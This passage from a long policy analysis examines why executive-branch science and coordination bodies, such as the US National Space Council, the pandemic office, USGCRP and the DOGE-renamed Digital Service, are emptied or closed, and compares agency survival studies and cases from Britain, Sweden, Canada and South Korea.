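The 1988 law is still in force, and Trump's order does not mention it, although many reports said he had revoked the council itself. One law firm wrote more precisely that the order ["effectively disbands"](*Trump Administration Refocuses on Space in New Executive Order*) the council. The law makes the vice president the council's chairman, so JD Vance appears to be its only member.

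### What OSTP has done with the job

OSTP took over quickly. In March 2026 Charlie Powell, its assistant director for space, told a conference that the office now brought the agencies together and integrated their decisions. ExecutiveGov's *OSTP Takes Lead in Coordinating National Space Policy After Council Revocation* also quotes him as saying that OSTP tries to be a good advocate for each agency's interests. That is a gentler approach than Quayle's staff took with NASA.

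The first major product was a new space transportation policy. Trump's order gave the science adviser 120 days to propose changes to the 2013 version, and the White House published *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) on 20 August, eight months after the order. The policy directs agencies to look for new launch and landing sites on federal land, according to Reuters' *Trump signs memo to help drastically boost US commercial space launches* (2026). In September, OSTP told American space companies to skip a French space summit, as Cowing (2026) reported in *OSTP To U.S. Space Companies*.

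One policy in eight months is faster than Obama's pace on the same subject, but it is too early to say that OSTP coordinates space policy better than a council would. Trump had already set the main goals, and settling a dispute between NASA and the Defense Department would be a harder test than writing a policy to meet them.

### Did the vice president matter?

The council is usually busier when the vice president is interested in it. It was influential under Johnson in 1961 and inactive under Humphrey, and it met more than twice as often under Pence as under Harris. The Space Review argues that most of the council's chairmen were not close allies of the president and had no strong political base in Washington, so agencies could ignore them.

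But an interested vice president has not been enough to keep the council open. Al Gore knew more about space than any vice president since Johnson, yet the council lapsed as soon as he took office. He later played a major part in bringing Russia into the space station programme without the council. A vice president whom the president trusts can work on space through other channels, and the title of chairman does little for one who lacks that trust.

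### Competition from other offices

Rivalry with other offices explains more. A president with a question about space can ask NASA's administrator, the defense secretary, the science adviser or the national security adviser. The council matters only if these officials agree to work through it, and they have usually had reasons not to. Vedda writes that senior managers at NASA and the Defense Department have disliked the idea of a council since 1958, because they expect it to slow decisions and stand between them and the president.

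The council was weakest in military space, where the government most needed a coordinator. The Space Review found no sign that the council's staff had much influence there under Kennedy, Nixon or the first President Bush. Pence's council may have done better, since its work included the plans for the Space Force. But the National Security Council already had the staff, security clearances and standing to deal with the military, while OSTP could deal with NASA. Once those two offices cooperated, as they have most of the time since the Carter administration, a president could close the space council and the work would still get done.

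This explanation only partly fits 1973. Rivals had left the council with little to do, but none of them took over its work. Nixon closed the science office at the same time, saying NASA and the other agencies could coordinate space activities themselves. For most of Ford's presidency, no White House office had specific responsibility for space.

The strength of the science adviser might help to explain why Trump revived the council in his first term and closed it in his second. When he revived it in June 2017, the posts of science adviser and OSTP director were both vacant. When he closed it in December 2025, Kratsios held both posts and could take over the council's work at once. This can't be the full explanation, because Trump's campaign had promised a council in October 2016, before there was a vacancy, and Biden kept the council even though he had given his science adviser cabinet rank.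 A science adviser who can take over the work makes the council easy to close, but the president must also want to close it.

### Would control over budgets have saved it?

The council could not move money between agencies. In 1998 an assistant secretary of the Air Force told Congress that Quayle's council had been useful for discussion but could not easily implement anything, because each agency had its own funding and legal powers. Biden's order let the council recommend budgets, and Trump closed it four years later. The NSTC also lacks control over agencies' budgets, so this weakness can't explain why only the NSTC lasted.

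Budgets may also matter, because a president who wants to cut NASA has little use for an office that is likely to oppose the cuts. The Space Review argued in 2004 that advocates want a council because it would lobby for space inside the White House, and that presidents resist one for the same reason. In 2025 Trump's budget office proposed cutting NASA by almost a quarter, and an industry representative quoted in SpaceNews' *The Trump administration will keep the National Space Council* complained that it had done so without a space council as a counterweight.

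### Why party doesn't explain it

The White House has changed parties five times while a space council existed in law and had the outgoing president's backing, or at least his tolerance.

| Change of party | State of the council | What the new president did |
|---|---|---|
| 1961, Eisenhower to Kennedy | Unused | Gave it a new chairman and used it within three months |
| 1969, Johnson to Nixon | No dedicated staff | Bypassed it at first, then appointed an executive secretary |
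| 1993, Bush to Clinton | Active | Left it unstaffed |
| 2021, Trump to Biden | Active | Kept it and signed a new order |
| 2025, Biden to Trump | No meeting for 13 months | Revoked its order after 11 months |

The council survived three of the five changes of the president's party that it faced. The 1973 closure came in the middle of Nixon's presidency. Even Clinton's decision to close the council was not clearly partisan, because he was cutting staff across the White House and George H. W. Bush had reportedly been unhappy with the council, whose Mars plan had become a political liability for him.

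The 2025 closure is the hardest to explain by party. Trump revoked Biden's order, so by then he may have seen the council partly as a Biden project. But he could have replaced that order with his own, as he did with PCAST in his first week, and he was still taking credit for the council in April. Musk's influence doesn't explain the closure well either, since he was already stepping back from government when the May reports appeared.

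A more likely reason is that Trump wanted to carry out existing policy rather than debate a new one. Scott Pace, who ran the council's staff in Trump's first term, told SpacePolicyOnline that the December order left most of that term's decisions in place and addressed "important implementation questions" (*Trump Issues Executive Order to Ensure U.S. Space Superiority*). If so, Trump's reason resembles Nixon's claim in 1973 that the main questions had been settled.

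The handover still made the closure easier, because the council's staff and members change with the administration and a new president has to rebuild it before it can do anything. OSTP, by contrast, keeps an office and a budget. A lawsuit like the one over Nixon's anti-poverty office is unlikely, because nobody loses a grant or a licence when a space council stops meeting. The 1988 law lets a president restart the council at any time, but a president could create a similar one by executive order without that law.

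## Can a body survive in name only?

The space council existed in law for 24 years without members or staff. Since January 2025, Donald Trump's administration has emptied two more statutory bodies, one that coordinated pandemic planning and one that coordinated climate research. Both reopened in July 2026, the pandemic body with a single official in charge and the climate body under a critic of mainstream climate science. The US Digital Service, which had no statute of its own, lost its name and most of its staff but kept doing much of its old work. The Office of the National Cyber Director got a new Senate-confirmed director within seven months of the handover.

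| Body | Legal basis | Lowest point after January 2025 | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | 2022 statute | No staff for about a year | One official in charge (July 2026) |
| US Global Change Research Program | 1990 statute | No coordination staff or website | New director, national assessment unfinished (September 2026) |
| US Digital Service | Executive action in 2014, new order in 2025 | About 50 staff, down from 220 | About 70 staff (January 2026) |
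| Office of the National Cyber Director | 2021 statute | No confirmed director for six months | Confirmed director (August 2025) |

### The pandemic office

Congress created the pandemic office in 2022 because of the government's mistakes during Covid-19. Under Joe Biden, its staff held regular meetings where agencies shared their plans for bird flu and other threats. Goodman reported for CNN that the staff numbered about 20 before Trump took office and then shrank to one. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024. The two counts may differ because one includes borrowed staff.

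In February 2025 the White House reportedly chose Gerald Parker, a former commander of the Army's infectious disease institute, to lead the office. According to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* (2025), the news relieved many experts, but he had left by the end of July. It is unclear whether he ever formally held the post. NOTUS says the administration appointed him to lead the office, but Think Global Health wrote six months into Trump's term that the office had had no director since the inauguration. The office was empty after he left.

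Some of the office's work moved elsewhere. Its staff had written a playbook for responding to outbreaks, which went to the National Security Council when they left. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that this council and two others now handle pandemic preparedness together. One former official believed people there had used the playbook but did not know how closely they followed it.

The clearest sign of lost capacity is a set of overdue research guidelines. In 2025 Trump paused research that could make pathogens more harmful and gave OSTP 180 days to issue new guidelines. A year later OSTP had not released them. A former official blamed turnover at OSTP and the National Security Council. Because the deadline applied to OSTP rather than the pandemic office, that office's closure can't fully explain the delay, but the office had helped finish similar policies under Biden.

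In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House borrowed Sara Brenner from the health department to lead the office. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists her as the office's director. Former officials thought she was well qualified but could not do the job alone. One said nobody could run the office "as an army of one".

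### The climate research programme

The US Global Change Research Program shows that a president can also revive an emptied body for a different purpose. Congress established the program in 1990 to coordinate research on climate, ecosystems and other global changes, and required a national assessment of these changes at least every four years. The program operates under the NSTC, and OSTP oversees it.

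The programme was smaller than its reported spending suggested. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) puts the research spending reported by member agencies for 2023 at about $4.2 billion. Congress gave that money directly to the agencies, and the programme had no authority over how they spent it. Its coordination office cost $8.1 million in 2020, or roughly 0.3% of reported spending. In August 2022 the office had 28 people, with three on loan from agencies and 25 working for a contractor under an agreement with NASA.

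The administration could therefore stop the coordination without changing the 1990 act or the agencies' research budgets. In April 2025 it removed the federal employees and halted the contract. ICF International held that contract, worth $33.9 million, to coordinate the sixth assessment, according to S&P Global (2026). The administration also dismissed the assessment's authors, and by July the programme's website was offline. It could not directly eliminate an assessment that Congress required, but it could cut off the assessment's "life support", according to Science News' *Losing a key U.S. climate report would hurt future disaster prep*.

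This was meant to do more than save money. Scientific American's *Why Trump Axed a Bedrock U.S. Climate Program* describes a plan Russell Vought, now Trump's budget director, published before the 2024 election. Vought wanted to reshape the programme because its findings made it harder to defend looser regulations in court. David Legates, who briefly led the programme near the end of Trump's first term, wanted to close it.

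The next steps were closer to Vought's plan. In December 2025 the administration invited researchers known for their scepticism about climate change to restart the sixth assessment, according to Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment*. The following July, *The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, 2026) reported that the programme had a new director, Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist who has called climate change an "imaginary problem". A White House spokesperson promised to restore the programme and make sure it "fulfills its legal mandate". Eos describes the new authors as already at work, but S&P Global reported that the assessment was still halted in July.

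The revived programme's first major product was a proposal to change the previous assessment, published in 2023. *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) reports that the August proposal would add caveats calling the assessment's worst-case projections "implausible", but no such caveat to the most optimistic ones.

In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), Kopp agreed that very high emissions are not the expected future, but argued that the administration should withdraw the amendment and address the question in the sixth assessment, through the process the 1990 act requires. Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026) describes that process as open, with several rounds of public review and no instructions to authors about which science to consider.

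The programme also offers a small test of how much a statute protects. By early 2025 it was working on two assessments, one on climate that Congress required and one on the condition of nature under an order from Biden. Trump revoked the order, and work on the nature assessment stopped. Work on the climate assessment stopped too, despite the statute, but only that assessment came back, because the government was still legally required to produce one. The statute sets the report's topics and timing, but the administration can choose its authors.

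### Why take over the Digital Service?

Barack Obama's administration set up the US Digital Service inside the budget office in 2014, after the failed launch of the health insurance site HealthCare.gov. The service's engineers and designers helped agencies fix their public websites and software. On 20 January 2025, Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting campaign led by Elon Musk.

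Trump's order moved the service out of the budget office and made it a separate unit of the Executive Office. It also created a temporary organization within the service, dedicated to the DOGE campaign and due to end on 4 July 2026. The service coordinated with teams in the agencies on staff reductions, deregulation and contract reviews, as well as technology.

Starting with an existing unit saved time. The Digital Service had about 220 employees in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and had hired most of them under an exception to the normal civil service process. It also already had an account, which Congress had provided for the "integrated, efficient, secure, and effective uses of information technology" and which the budget director could use to transfer money to other agencies. Trump's order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government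 Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), described DOGE's purpose in similar terms, as modernizing federal technology and software.

The account was small, but agencies could also pay into it. House Budget Committee Democrats, who are political opponents of DOGE, calculated that it had received $8 million in the 2024 budget and that the administration had made more than $39 million available to DOGE by 8 February 2025. They said the source of the extra money was unclear.

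Trump had first presented DOGE as a group outside government, and several organizations sued within minutes of his inauguration. They argued that it was an advisory committee and so had to open its records and include a fair balance of views. Roll Call's *‘DOGE’ formally established under White House* (2025) noted that the takeover could help deflect these claims by putting DOGE inside an existing federal office.

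The same arrangement created a different legal weakness. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation argued that the service could not lawfully sell its help to other agencies, because the law on such agreements lets an agency do only what it is already authorized to do. Congress had given the service no authority. If the argument is right, much of DOGE's funding and many of its staff loans had no legal basis.

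The Digital Service was easy to take over because Congress had funded it without assigning it any duties. When Congress assigns a task to a particular agency, a president generally can't reassign it to another, and the executive branch can't freely move the money. No such law required the Digital Service to repair websites, so one order was enough to change its name, its place in the White House and its mission.

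### What is left of it?

The new mission faded faster than the old one. Musk left in May 2025, and by November the temporary organization had only one or two people, while the original service had about 50, according to Washington Technology's *DOGE no longer has ‘centralized leadership’ under White House tech team* (2025). Those 50 were still modernizing systems at agencies such as the departments of State and Veterans Affairs. Nextgov's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026) reported that the service had about 70 staff in January and was recruiting.

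GAO's *DOGE* (2026) counted 206 people who had worked for DOGE in the Executive Office over the first year, at least 128 of whom had left by the end of January. The count includes everyone employed by the renamed service, even those doing its original work, so it doesn't show how many of Musk's recruits had left.

The temporary organization ended on schedule, but the order set no end date for the service. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) reports that the White House requested $35 million for the service in April 2026. Its acting head, Amy Gleason, took another job at the health department but said the service was "largely continuing that same mission" as its predecessor. Several DOGE veterans moved to the National Design Studio, a newer temporary group that redesigns government websites.

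The service's name, like that of Richard Nixon's energy staff, was a poor indication of its work. The service lost about two-thirds of its staff but outlasted the cost-cutting. Demand from agencies probably helped, because they still had old software to replace after Musk left.

### The cyber director's office

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in the same defence act that set up the National AI Initiative Office. The cyber director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies' work on it. Trump vetoed the act for reasons unrelated to the cyber office, but Congress overrode him and the act became law on 1 January 2021. In his second term, Trump nominated Sean Cairncross, a former Republican Party official, as director, and the Senate confirmed him in August 2025 by 59 votes to 35.

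A confirmed director is good evidence of the office's standing with the president, but weaker evidence of its staff and budget. For example, the office's first director started in mid-2021, but Congress provided no dedicated money until that November, when it included $21 million for the office in an infrastructure law.

The pandemic and cybersecurity offices are useful to compare because they have similar origins. In May 2018, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, merged the National Security Council's global health unit into a larger one and abolished the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator. Congress later created a permanent office for each subject by statute. Both statutes were recent, and both offices developed under Biden, so neither the kind of law nor the party that first ran them can easily explain why the pandemic office emptied while the cybersecurity office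 got a new director.

The Senate confirms the cyber director but not the pandemic director. Confirmation gives senators a chance to ask about plans for the office, but they can't force a president to nominate anyone. In Trump's first term, OSTP went two years without a confirmed director.

The politics of each office's subject probably mattered more. The pandemic office was associated with Biden's response to Covid-19, and the White House was still attacking "prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates" when it reopened the office in 2026. Cybersecurity divides the parties much less. It also involves frequent incidents that a president must deal with, whereas a pandemic office may seem unnecessary until there is an outbreak. That explanation fits the timing of Brenner's appointment, though two offices are too few to prove it.

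### How can a president empty a statutory body?

A president can leave a body's posts vacant, end its contracts, send borrowed staff back to their agencies or withhold its money. These steps don't formally abolish the body, so they don't need an act of Congress, although withholding money without Congress's consent may be illegal.

| Method | What Congress can do | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
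| Leave posts vacant | Hold hearings, delay other nominees, limit the service of acting officials | Overturn some decisions by an official who was serving unlawfully, but not choose a nominee |
| End contracts | Pay for permanent staff, or require spending on specified work | Award the contractor money, though it will seldom restore the work |
| Send borrowed staff home | Fund posts that belong to the body | Little, since agencies usually have no duty to lend staff |
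| Withhold money | Refuse to cancel the funding, or ask GAO to investigate and sue | Order the money's release if someone has the right to sue |

The climate programme was exposed to three of these methods. Its coordination office had only borrowed and contracted workers, and NASA's budget covered the contract. Congress had never given the programme its own appropriation, so the administration didn't have to withhold one. Permanent staff would have been harder to remove, and a separate appropriation would at least have forced the administration to explain why it wasn't spending the money.

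After Nixon refused to spend funds that Congress had approved, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress, and can withhold the money for only 45 days of congressional session while waiting for an answer. GAO can sue if the president then refuses to release it. In September 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid, ruling preliminarily that the act probably prevented the aid groups from suing as they had. The ruling makes enforcement depend more on Congress and GAO.

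### Who can go to court?

Courts are most useful when a statute sets a specific duty, money is available and somebody has suffered a direct loss. The 1973 case over the Office of Economic Opportunity's grants met all three conditions. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its review of a nuclear waste site. The Congressional Research Service quotes the court's reasoning that a president must follow statutory mandates while appropriated money remains, unless the president has a constitutional objection.

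A coordination body rarely meets all three conditions. An agency loses something when it misses a planning meeting, but agencies don't normally sue the president. A city that wanted help preparing for an outbreak would struggle to prove that an empty White House office had caused it a specific injury. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the need to show a direct injury may be why courts have seldom tested how far a president can reorganize the government.

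The climate assessment is the best candidate for a lawsuit, because the act names a product and a deadline. The Congressional Research Service says the next one is due in 2027, although the programme had planned to publish it in 2028. But the deadline did not keep earlier assessments on schedule. The first appeared in 2000, ten years after the act, and the second in 2009. Even if a court ordered a new assessment, the administration might choose its own authors and meet the deadline without restoring the old process.

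Congress can do more than a court, but it needs information and enough votes. In September 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to OSTP director Michael Kratsios urging him to remove Wielicki (*Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Removal of Wielicki*, 2026). Her letter could pressure Kratsios but not compel him. GAO had trouble finding out who worked for DOGE. Ten of the 25 agencies it asked had not provided the information by late July 2026, and White House officials did not respond to its requests for interviews.

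Outside groups can also request documents, as American Oversight (2026) did in July 2026 when it sought records on pandemic planning and the role of the pandemic director. Such requests may reveal whether an office is working, but they can't provide it with staff.

Congress has the most control when it designs and funds a body, before a hostile president arrives. It can give the body its own employees and budget, assign it specific tasks, and require regular reports on staffing. These measures would make it harder to empty the office by cancelling one contract. House appropriators have already asked the renamed Digital Service for quarterly reports on its hires and staff loans.

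## Do the same patterns appear in other countries?

Some of them do. British governments have been about as likely to close agencies their own party created as those the other party created, but new ministers tend to close agencies that earlier ministers set up. Swedish agencies are more like American ones in that they are more likely to end when their creators' opponents are in power. Statutes probably protect a body less where one party controls both the government and the legislature. In Canada, Britain, South Korea and the European Commission, leaders have also dropped science offices that a colleague from their own party had created only a few years earlier.

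### What is a statute worth against a parliamentary majority?

A US president who wants to abolish a statutory office has to persuade Congress, which the other party may control. A British or Canadian prime minister usually leads the largest party in the elected chamber. In those countries a statute delays a body's closure but seldom prevents it, because the government can pass an act to close the body if it is willing to spend the time.

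In 2010, Britain's Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition reviewed 901 public bodies and proposed to abolish 192 and merge another 118. Many had a statutory basis, so the government asked Parliament for a single act covering all of them instead of a separate act for each. O'Leary (2015), in *Agency termination in the UK*, describes how the bill went through many amendments and long delays before it passed in 2011. The act let ministers close or merge the listed bodies by order, a power similar to the one Richard Nixon used against the White House science office in 1973.

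The government could close bodies with no statutory basis without waiting for the act. The act became law in December 2011, and by January 2012, 56 of the 192 bodies had closed, ten of them before the government published its proposals.

No British study isolates the effect of a statute on a body's survival. The closest substitute is comparing types of body, because the more substantial types often have their own legal basis. But those types also have more staff and cost more to close, which may also help them survive.

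The study of New Deal agencies by Boin and colleagues covers 63 bodies, all American, so it can't show whether the patterns appear in other countries. But it gives another reason for caution about the effect of statutes. Bodies that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 for the rest, yet the difference was no longer significant once the models accounted for other features. With so few bodies, the models could easily have missed a moderate effect.

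In the New Deal data, being close to the president also appears to help a body survive for about four years and then to hurt its chances. That would fit the experience of many White House councils, but the evidence for the reversal is only borderline significant.

### Does it matter which party created a body?

The largest British study did not find the same pattern. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 regulators, grant-giving bodies, advisory panels and similar organizations between 1985 and 2008. Of these, 420 ended, or about 7.4% a year. That is nearly twice the rate in Lewis's American data, although Greasley and Hanretty also counted renamings and mergers as endings.

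They used the same kind of hazard model as Lewis but placed each government on a left–right scale, based on a computer analysis of its budget speeches, instead of relying on party labels. They then measured the distance between the government that created a body and the one in office each year. If the American pattern held, a body would face a higher risk of termination when that distance was greater.

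| Condition | Hazard multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Government further from the one that created the body | 1.00 | 0.89–1.12 |
| Government further to the right | 1.19 | 1.06–1.32 |
| Executive body or non-ministerial department, compared with an advisory body | 0.54 | 0.42–0.70 |
| Regulator, compared with a body representing users or interest groups | 0.50 | 0.34–0.75 |
| Source of expertise, compared with a body representing users or interest groups | 0.76 | 0.57–1.00 |

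The first two rows give the effect of one standard deviation, which for distance is about 8.5 points on the scale. For a gap three times as large, the top of the range implies a hazard only about 42% higher, compared with Lewis's estimate of 68% higher under a president from a different party. The British estimate is therefore fairly precise and shows little or no effect, at least on this measure.

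The main weakness is that power changed hands only once in this period, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in May 1997. Bodies that the Conservatives had created then faced eleven years of Labour government, but no body that Labour created faced a Conservative government before the data ended. Another weakness is that the scale tracks budget policy, so it could miss other reasons a new government might dislike a body.

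Greasley and Hanretty offer three explanations for the result. British governments may not design bodies to entrench their own preferences. Each party may avoid closing the other's bodies because it expects the other to retaliate when it returns to power. Or the bodies may adapt well enough to a new government that it would gain little by closing them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but the third seems the most relevant to a science office, which usually works on questions set by the government of the day.

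A body's purpose and type mattered more than its origin. If Britain had its own National Battery Council (an expert panel advising ministers) and a battery regulator with executive status, the coefficients imply that the council's hazard of closure would be about 2.8 times the regulator's. If the regulator had a 3% chance of closing each year, it would have an 86% chance of lasting a five-year parliament, compared with 65% for the council.

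The regulator may have an advantage because closing it would provoke a reaction. In 2010 the press reported that the coalition might abolish the Food Standards Agency, which Labour had set up after a decade of food scares. The coalition kept the agency but took away its work on labelling and authenticity. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to those changes. Few people would blame a prime minister in the same way for dropping a science council.

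### New ministers close their predecessors' agencies

*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) reaches a different conclusion about Britain. It covers executive agencies, the units within departments that run services, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to end agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention.

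Performance did not seem to matter. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to end, and the replacements did no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the annual budget had some protection, which a coordination body without its own income would lack.

Differences in what the two studies covered and measured help reconcile their findings. Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies, which are closer to ministers and easier for them to rearrange. They also measured the distance between whole governments, but a minister may want to make a mark even after replacing a colleague from the same party. British ministers change posts often, so an agency may face several new ones between elections.

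The UK Space Agency is a recent example of a party ending a body it created. A Labour government launched the agency in 2010, and another Labour government announced on 20 August 2025 that the agency's parent department would absorb it, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The Institute for Government's *Abolishing public bodies* (2023) found that governments have generally ended executive agencies in this way, while bodies further from ministers more often joined other organizations or lost their functions.

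A White House council, like an executive agency, serves a leader who can close it without asking the legislature. James and colleagues' finding is therefore probably the better guide to a council's risks, even though the agencies they studied delivered services and a council does not.

### What the 2010 review spared

Labour had created almost half of the 901 bodies that the Conservative-led coalition reviewed, so O'Leary could run a test that Greasley and Hanretty could not. He used the published decisions to see which kinds of body the government planned to keep. After he accounted for age and type, the government was no less likely to choose to keep bodies created by Labour than those created by the Conservatives. It was slightly more likely to choose to keep older bodies than younger ones.

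Advisory bodies' odds of survival were roughly a fifth of those for other types. O'Leary argues that they were easy to close. Most had no staff, offices or budget of their own, and few had beneficiaries who would fight for them. About 65% of the bodies that the government planned to abolish had no separate budget, so closing them reduced the count without saving much money.

A few large decisions may distort these results. For example, the government planned to cut the number of committees that advise on appointing magistrates from 101 to 48, and O'Leary coded this as 53 separate losses. His study also measures what the government intended in 2010, and some bodies listed for abolition survive. Still, the number of advisory bodies kept falling, from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 in 2022, according to Institute for Government figures in Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*.

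Ministers lost less advice than one might infer from the fall. O'Leary notes that the government planned to turn many advisory bodies into panels of experts inside departments. On the five measures of survival, bodies that became panels lost their legal existence and often their name, but kept their function.

O'Leary also suggests that Britain's civil service reduced the effect of party. Ministers chose the policy, but politically neutral officials who had also served the previous government did much of the work of assessing each body. This explanation is plausible, although a parliamentary committee found that departments had applied the official tests inconsistently.

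### Sweden looks more like the United States

Party does matter in Sweden, where agencies were significantly more likely to end under an ideological opponent of the government that designed them than under an ally. Holmgren's *Endogenous Bureaucracy* (2015) traced every agency created within the Swedish executive between 1960 and 2011. Power changed sides five times in those years, so Sweden is a better test of political turnover than Britain, where it changed sides once between 1985 and 2008.

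A parliamentary system therefore doesn't remove the effect of party. Britain may be unusual, or the two countries' results may differ because the studies measured political distance and endings differently.

A companion study, *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, extends the Swedish data to 2014 and finds that an agency's risk of termination was considerably greater when the government's ideological opponents had appointed its head. Swedish agency heads serve fixed terms, so a new government inherits its predecessor's appointees, and reorganizing an agency is one way to get around them.

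Lewis found that American agencies whose heads had fixed terms lasted longer. In Sweden, however, a fixed term can give a new government a reason to close an agency, because the term protects the agency's head from removal. The two countries may differ because a Swedish government can reorganize an agency more easily than a president can get an act through Congress.

### Six closures in four systems

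The histories of individual science bodies give a closer view of who closed them and why.

| Body | Created | Legal basis | Dropped | Same party? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science Council of Canada | 1966, Liberals | Statute | 1992, Progressive Conservatives | No | Savings |
| Canada's National Science Advisor | 2004, Liberals | Government appointment | 2008, Conservatives | No | A new science strategy |
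| UK National Space Council | 2020, Conservatives | Prime minister's decision | 2022, Conservatives | Yes | Fewer cabinet committees |
| UK National Science and Technology Council | 2021, Conservatives | Prime minister's decision | 2022, Conservatives | Yes | Fewer cabinet committees |
| South Korea's standing science commission | 2011, conservatives | Statute | 2013, conservatives | Yes | A new science ministry |
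| European Commission's chief scientific adviser | 2012, centre-right | Commission president's decision | 2014, centre-right | Yes | The president's term had ended |

In four of the six cases, the leader who dropped the body came from the same party or political family as the one who created it. Six hand-picked cases can't show how common this is, but they show that a body can be dropped without a change of party.

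### Canada has closed its science office twice

The Science Council of Canada was a statutory body that studied science policy and published its advice. It survived three changes of party before Brian Mulroney's government announced its closure in the February 1992 budget, along with that of the Economic Council and dozens of other bodies. The government needed an act of Parliament to dissolve the council, and its majority passed one the following year. The council had already wound down by then, so its statutory status gave it very little extra time.

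In 1987 Mulroney had set up a National Advisory Board on Science and Technology, which he chaired himself. Like the White House space council, the Science Council was easier to close because the leader had another source of advice.

Canada then tried a single adviser. Paul Martin's Liberal government appointed the chemist Arthur Carty as national science adviser in 2004, without establishing the post by statute. Stephen Harper's Conservatives won power in 2006 and had the adviser report to the department Industry Canada instead of the prime minister. According to Physics Today's *Canada abolishes science adviser post* (2008), Carty said he had lost access to the highest levels of government and had not been asked for advice by them since the move. The post ended in March 2008.

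The government gave a vague reason for closing the office. In Research Money's *Arthur Carty critical of government decision to eliminate national science advisor position*, Carty recalls learning in October 2007 that it would close "with the evolution of the S&T Strategy". That strategy had created a new outside council on science and innovation. When a committee of the House of Commons of Canada (2008) took up the closure that March, Carty told its members he could "only speculate on the reasons", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He thought an advisory committee should supplement an adviser, and he saw no sense in cutting the adviser's link to the prime minister.

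Harper's government closed the Liberal-created office within about two years of coming to power, which fits the American pattern. But the office had problems before it moved. Carty admitted that it had been poorly placed in the bureaucracy from the start and that a lack of access had frustrated him. Calamai's opinion column *A science job for the options czar* attributed the move to Kevin Lynch, the head of the civil service, who was clearing units out of the prime minister's department. If that is right, a career official did much to weaken the office before any politician decided to close it.

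The closure left Canada one of the few advanced industrial countries without a national science adviser, as Research Money's *Government closes Office of the National Science Advisor* noted at the time. In 2013 Kennedy Stewart, a New Democrat member of Parliament, proposed a bill to create a science officer who would report to Parliament rather than the government, but it did not pass.

Justin Trudeau, a Liberal, revived the role in September 2017 by appointing the biochemist Mona Nemer as chief science advisor. She reported to both the prime minister and the science minister, which restored the link to the prime minister that Carty had lost. Like Carty's post, hers rests on a government appointment, so a later prime minister could end it as easily as Harper ended his. It survived Trudeau's departure in March 2025, but his successor, Mark Carney, is also a Liberal.

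### Britain's adviser outlasted its councils

In 1964, Harold Wilson's Labour government appointed Solly Zuckerman as the first chief scientific adviser to the whole British government. No statute requires the post. It lost some standing in the mid-1970s, when less senior officials took over the work, but it recovered in the 1980s and has lasted through six changes of party.

Individual advisers have also stayed through these changes. Robert May served both John Major and Tony Blair, and John Beddington served Gordon Brown and David Cameron. Angela McLean took the post under the Conservatives in 2023 and remained after Labour won in 2024. An American science adviser who stayed on under a president of the other party would be very unusual.

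The cabinet-level councils had a much shorter and less stable history. Boris Johnson's government set up a National Space Council in 2020 and a National Science and Technology Council in 2021. Johnson chaired the second himself and gave it a secretariat of civil servants under his chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance. Both councils were cabinet committees, which a prime minister can create or drop by changing the list of committees.

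Liz Truss dropped both the science council and the space council in September 2022 when she reduced the number of committees. Rishi Sunak replaced her seven weeks later, brought back the science council that autumn and revived the space council in 2023. All three prime ministers were Conservatives, and Truss could end the councils without opposing their work.

The American NSTC is also a committee of senior ministers, yet it has lasted since 1993. This may be partly because the executive order that created it stays in force until a president revokes it, whereas a new British prime minister routinely draws up a new list of committees.

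Britain also has an outside panel comparable to PCAST, the Council for Science and Technology, which John Major's government created in 1993. Later governments of both parties have kept it and changed its members gradually instead of dismissing everyone at each handover. Its survival is an exception to the high closure rate among British advisory bodies, and the chief scientific adviser's office has always supported it.

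### South Korea's constitution permits a council but doesn't require one

South Korea has a directly elected president, so it is closer to the United States than the other three cases are. Article 127 of its 1987 constitution commits the state to developing science and technology and provides that the president "may" establish advisory bodies for that purpose. A 1991 law created the Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology under this article.

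The advisory council has survived five changes of party. The constitution probably explains only a little of this, because its clause on the council permits the body but doesn't require it, so a president could close the council without breaching the clause. The clause does make the council easier to justify. Presidents have also been free to change the council. Lee Myung-bak, a conservative, added education to its name and remit in 2008, and his successor removed education from both.

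The bodies that coordinate research spending have changed far more:

- **1999:** Kim Dae-jung, a liberal, set up a National Science and Technology Council with himself in the chair.
- **2011:** Lee turned it into a standing commission with its own head, permanent staff and a role in allocating research budgets.
- **2013:** Park Geun-hye, a conservative like Lee, abolished the commission. She gave its budget work to a new science ministry and created a weaker council under the prime minister.
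- **2018:** Moon Jae-in, a liberal, merged that council into the advisory council, which he chaired.

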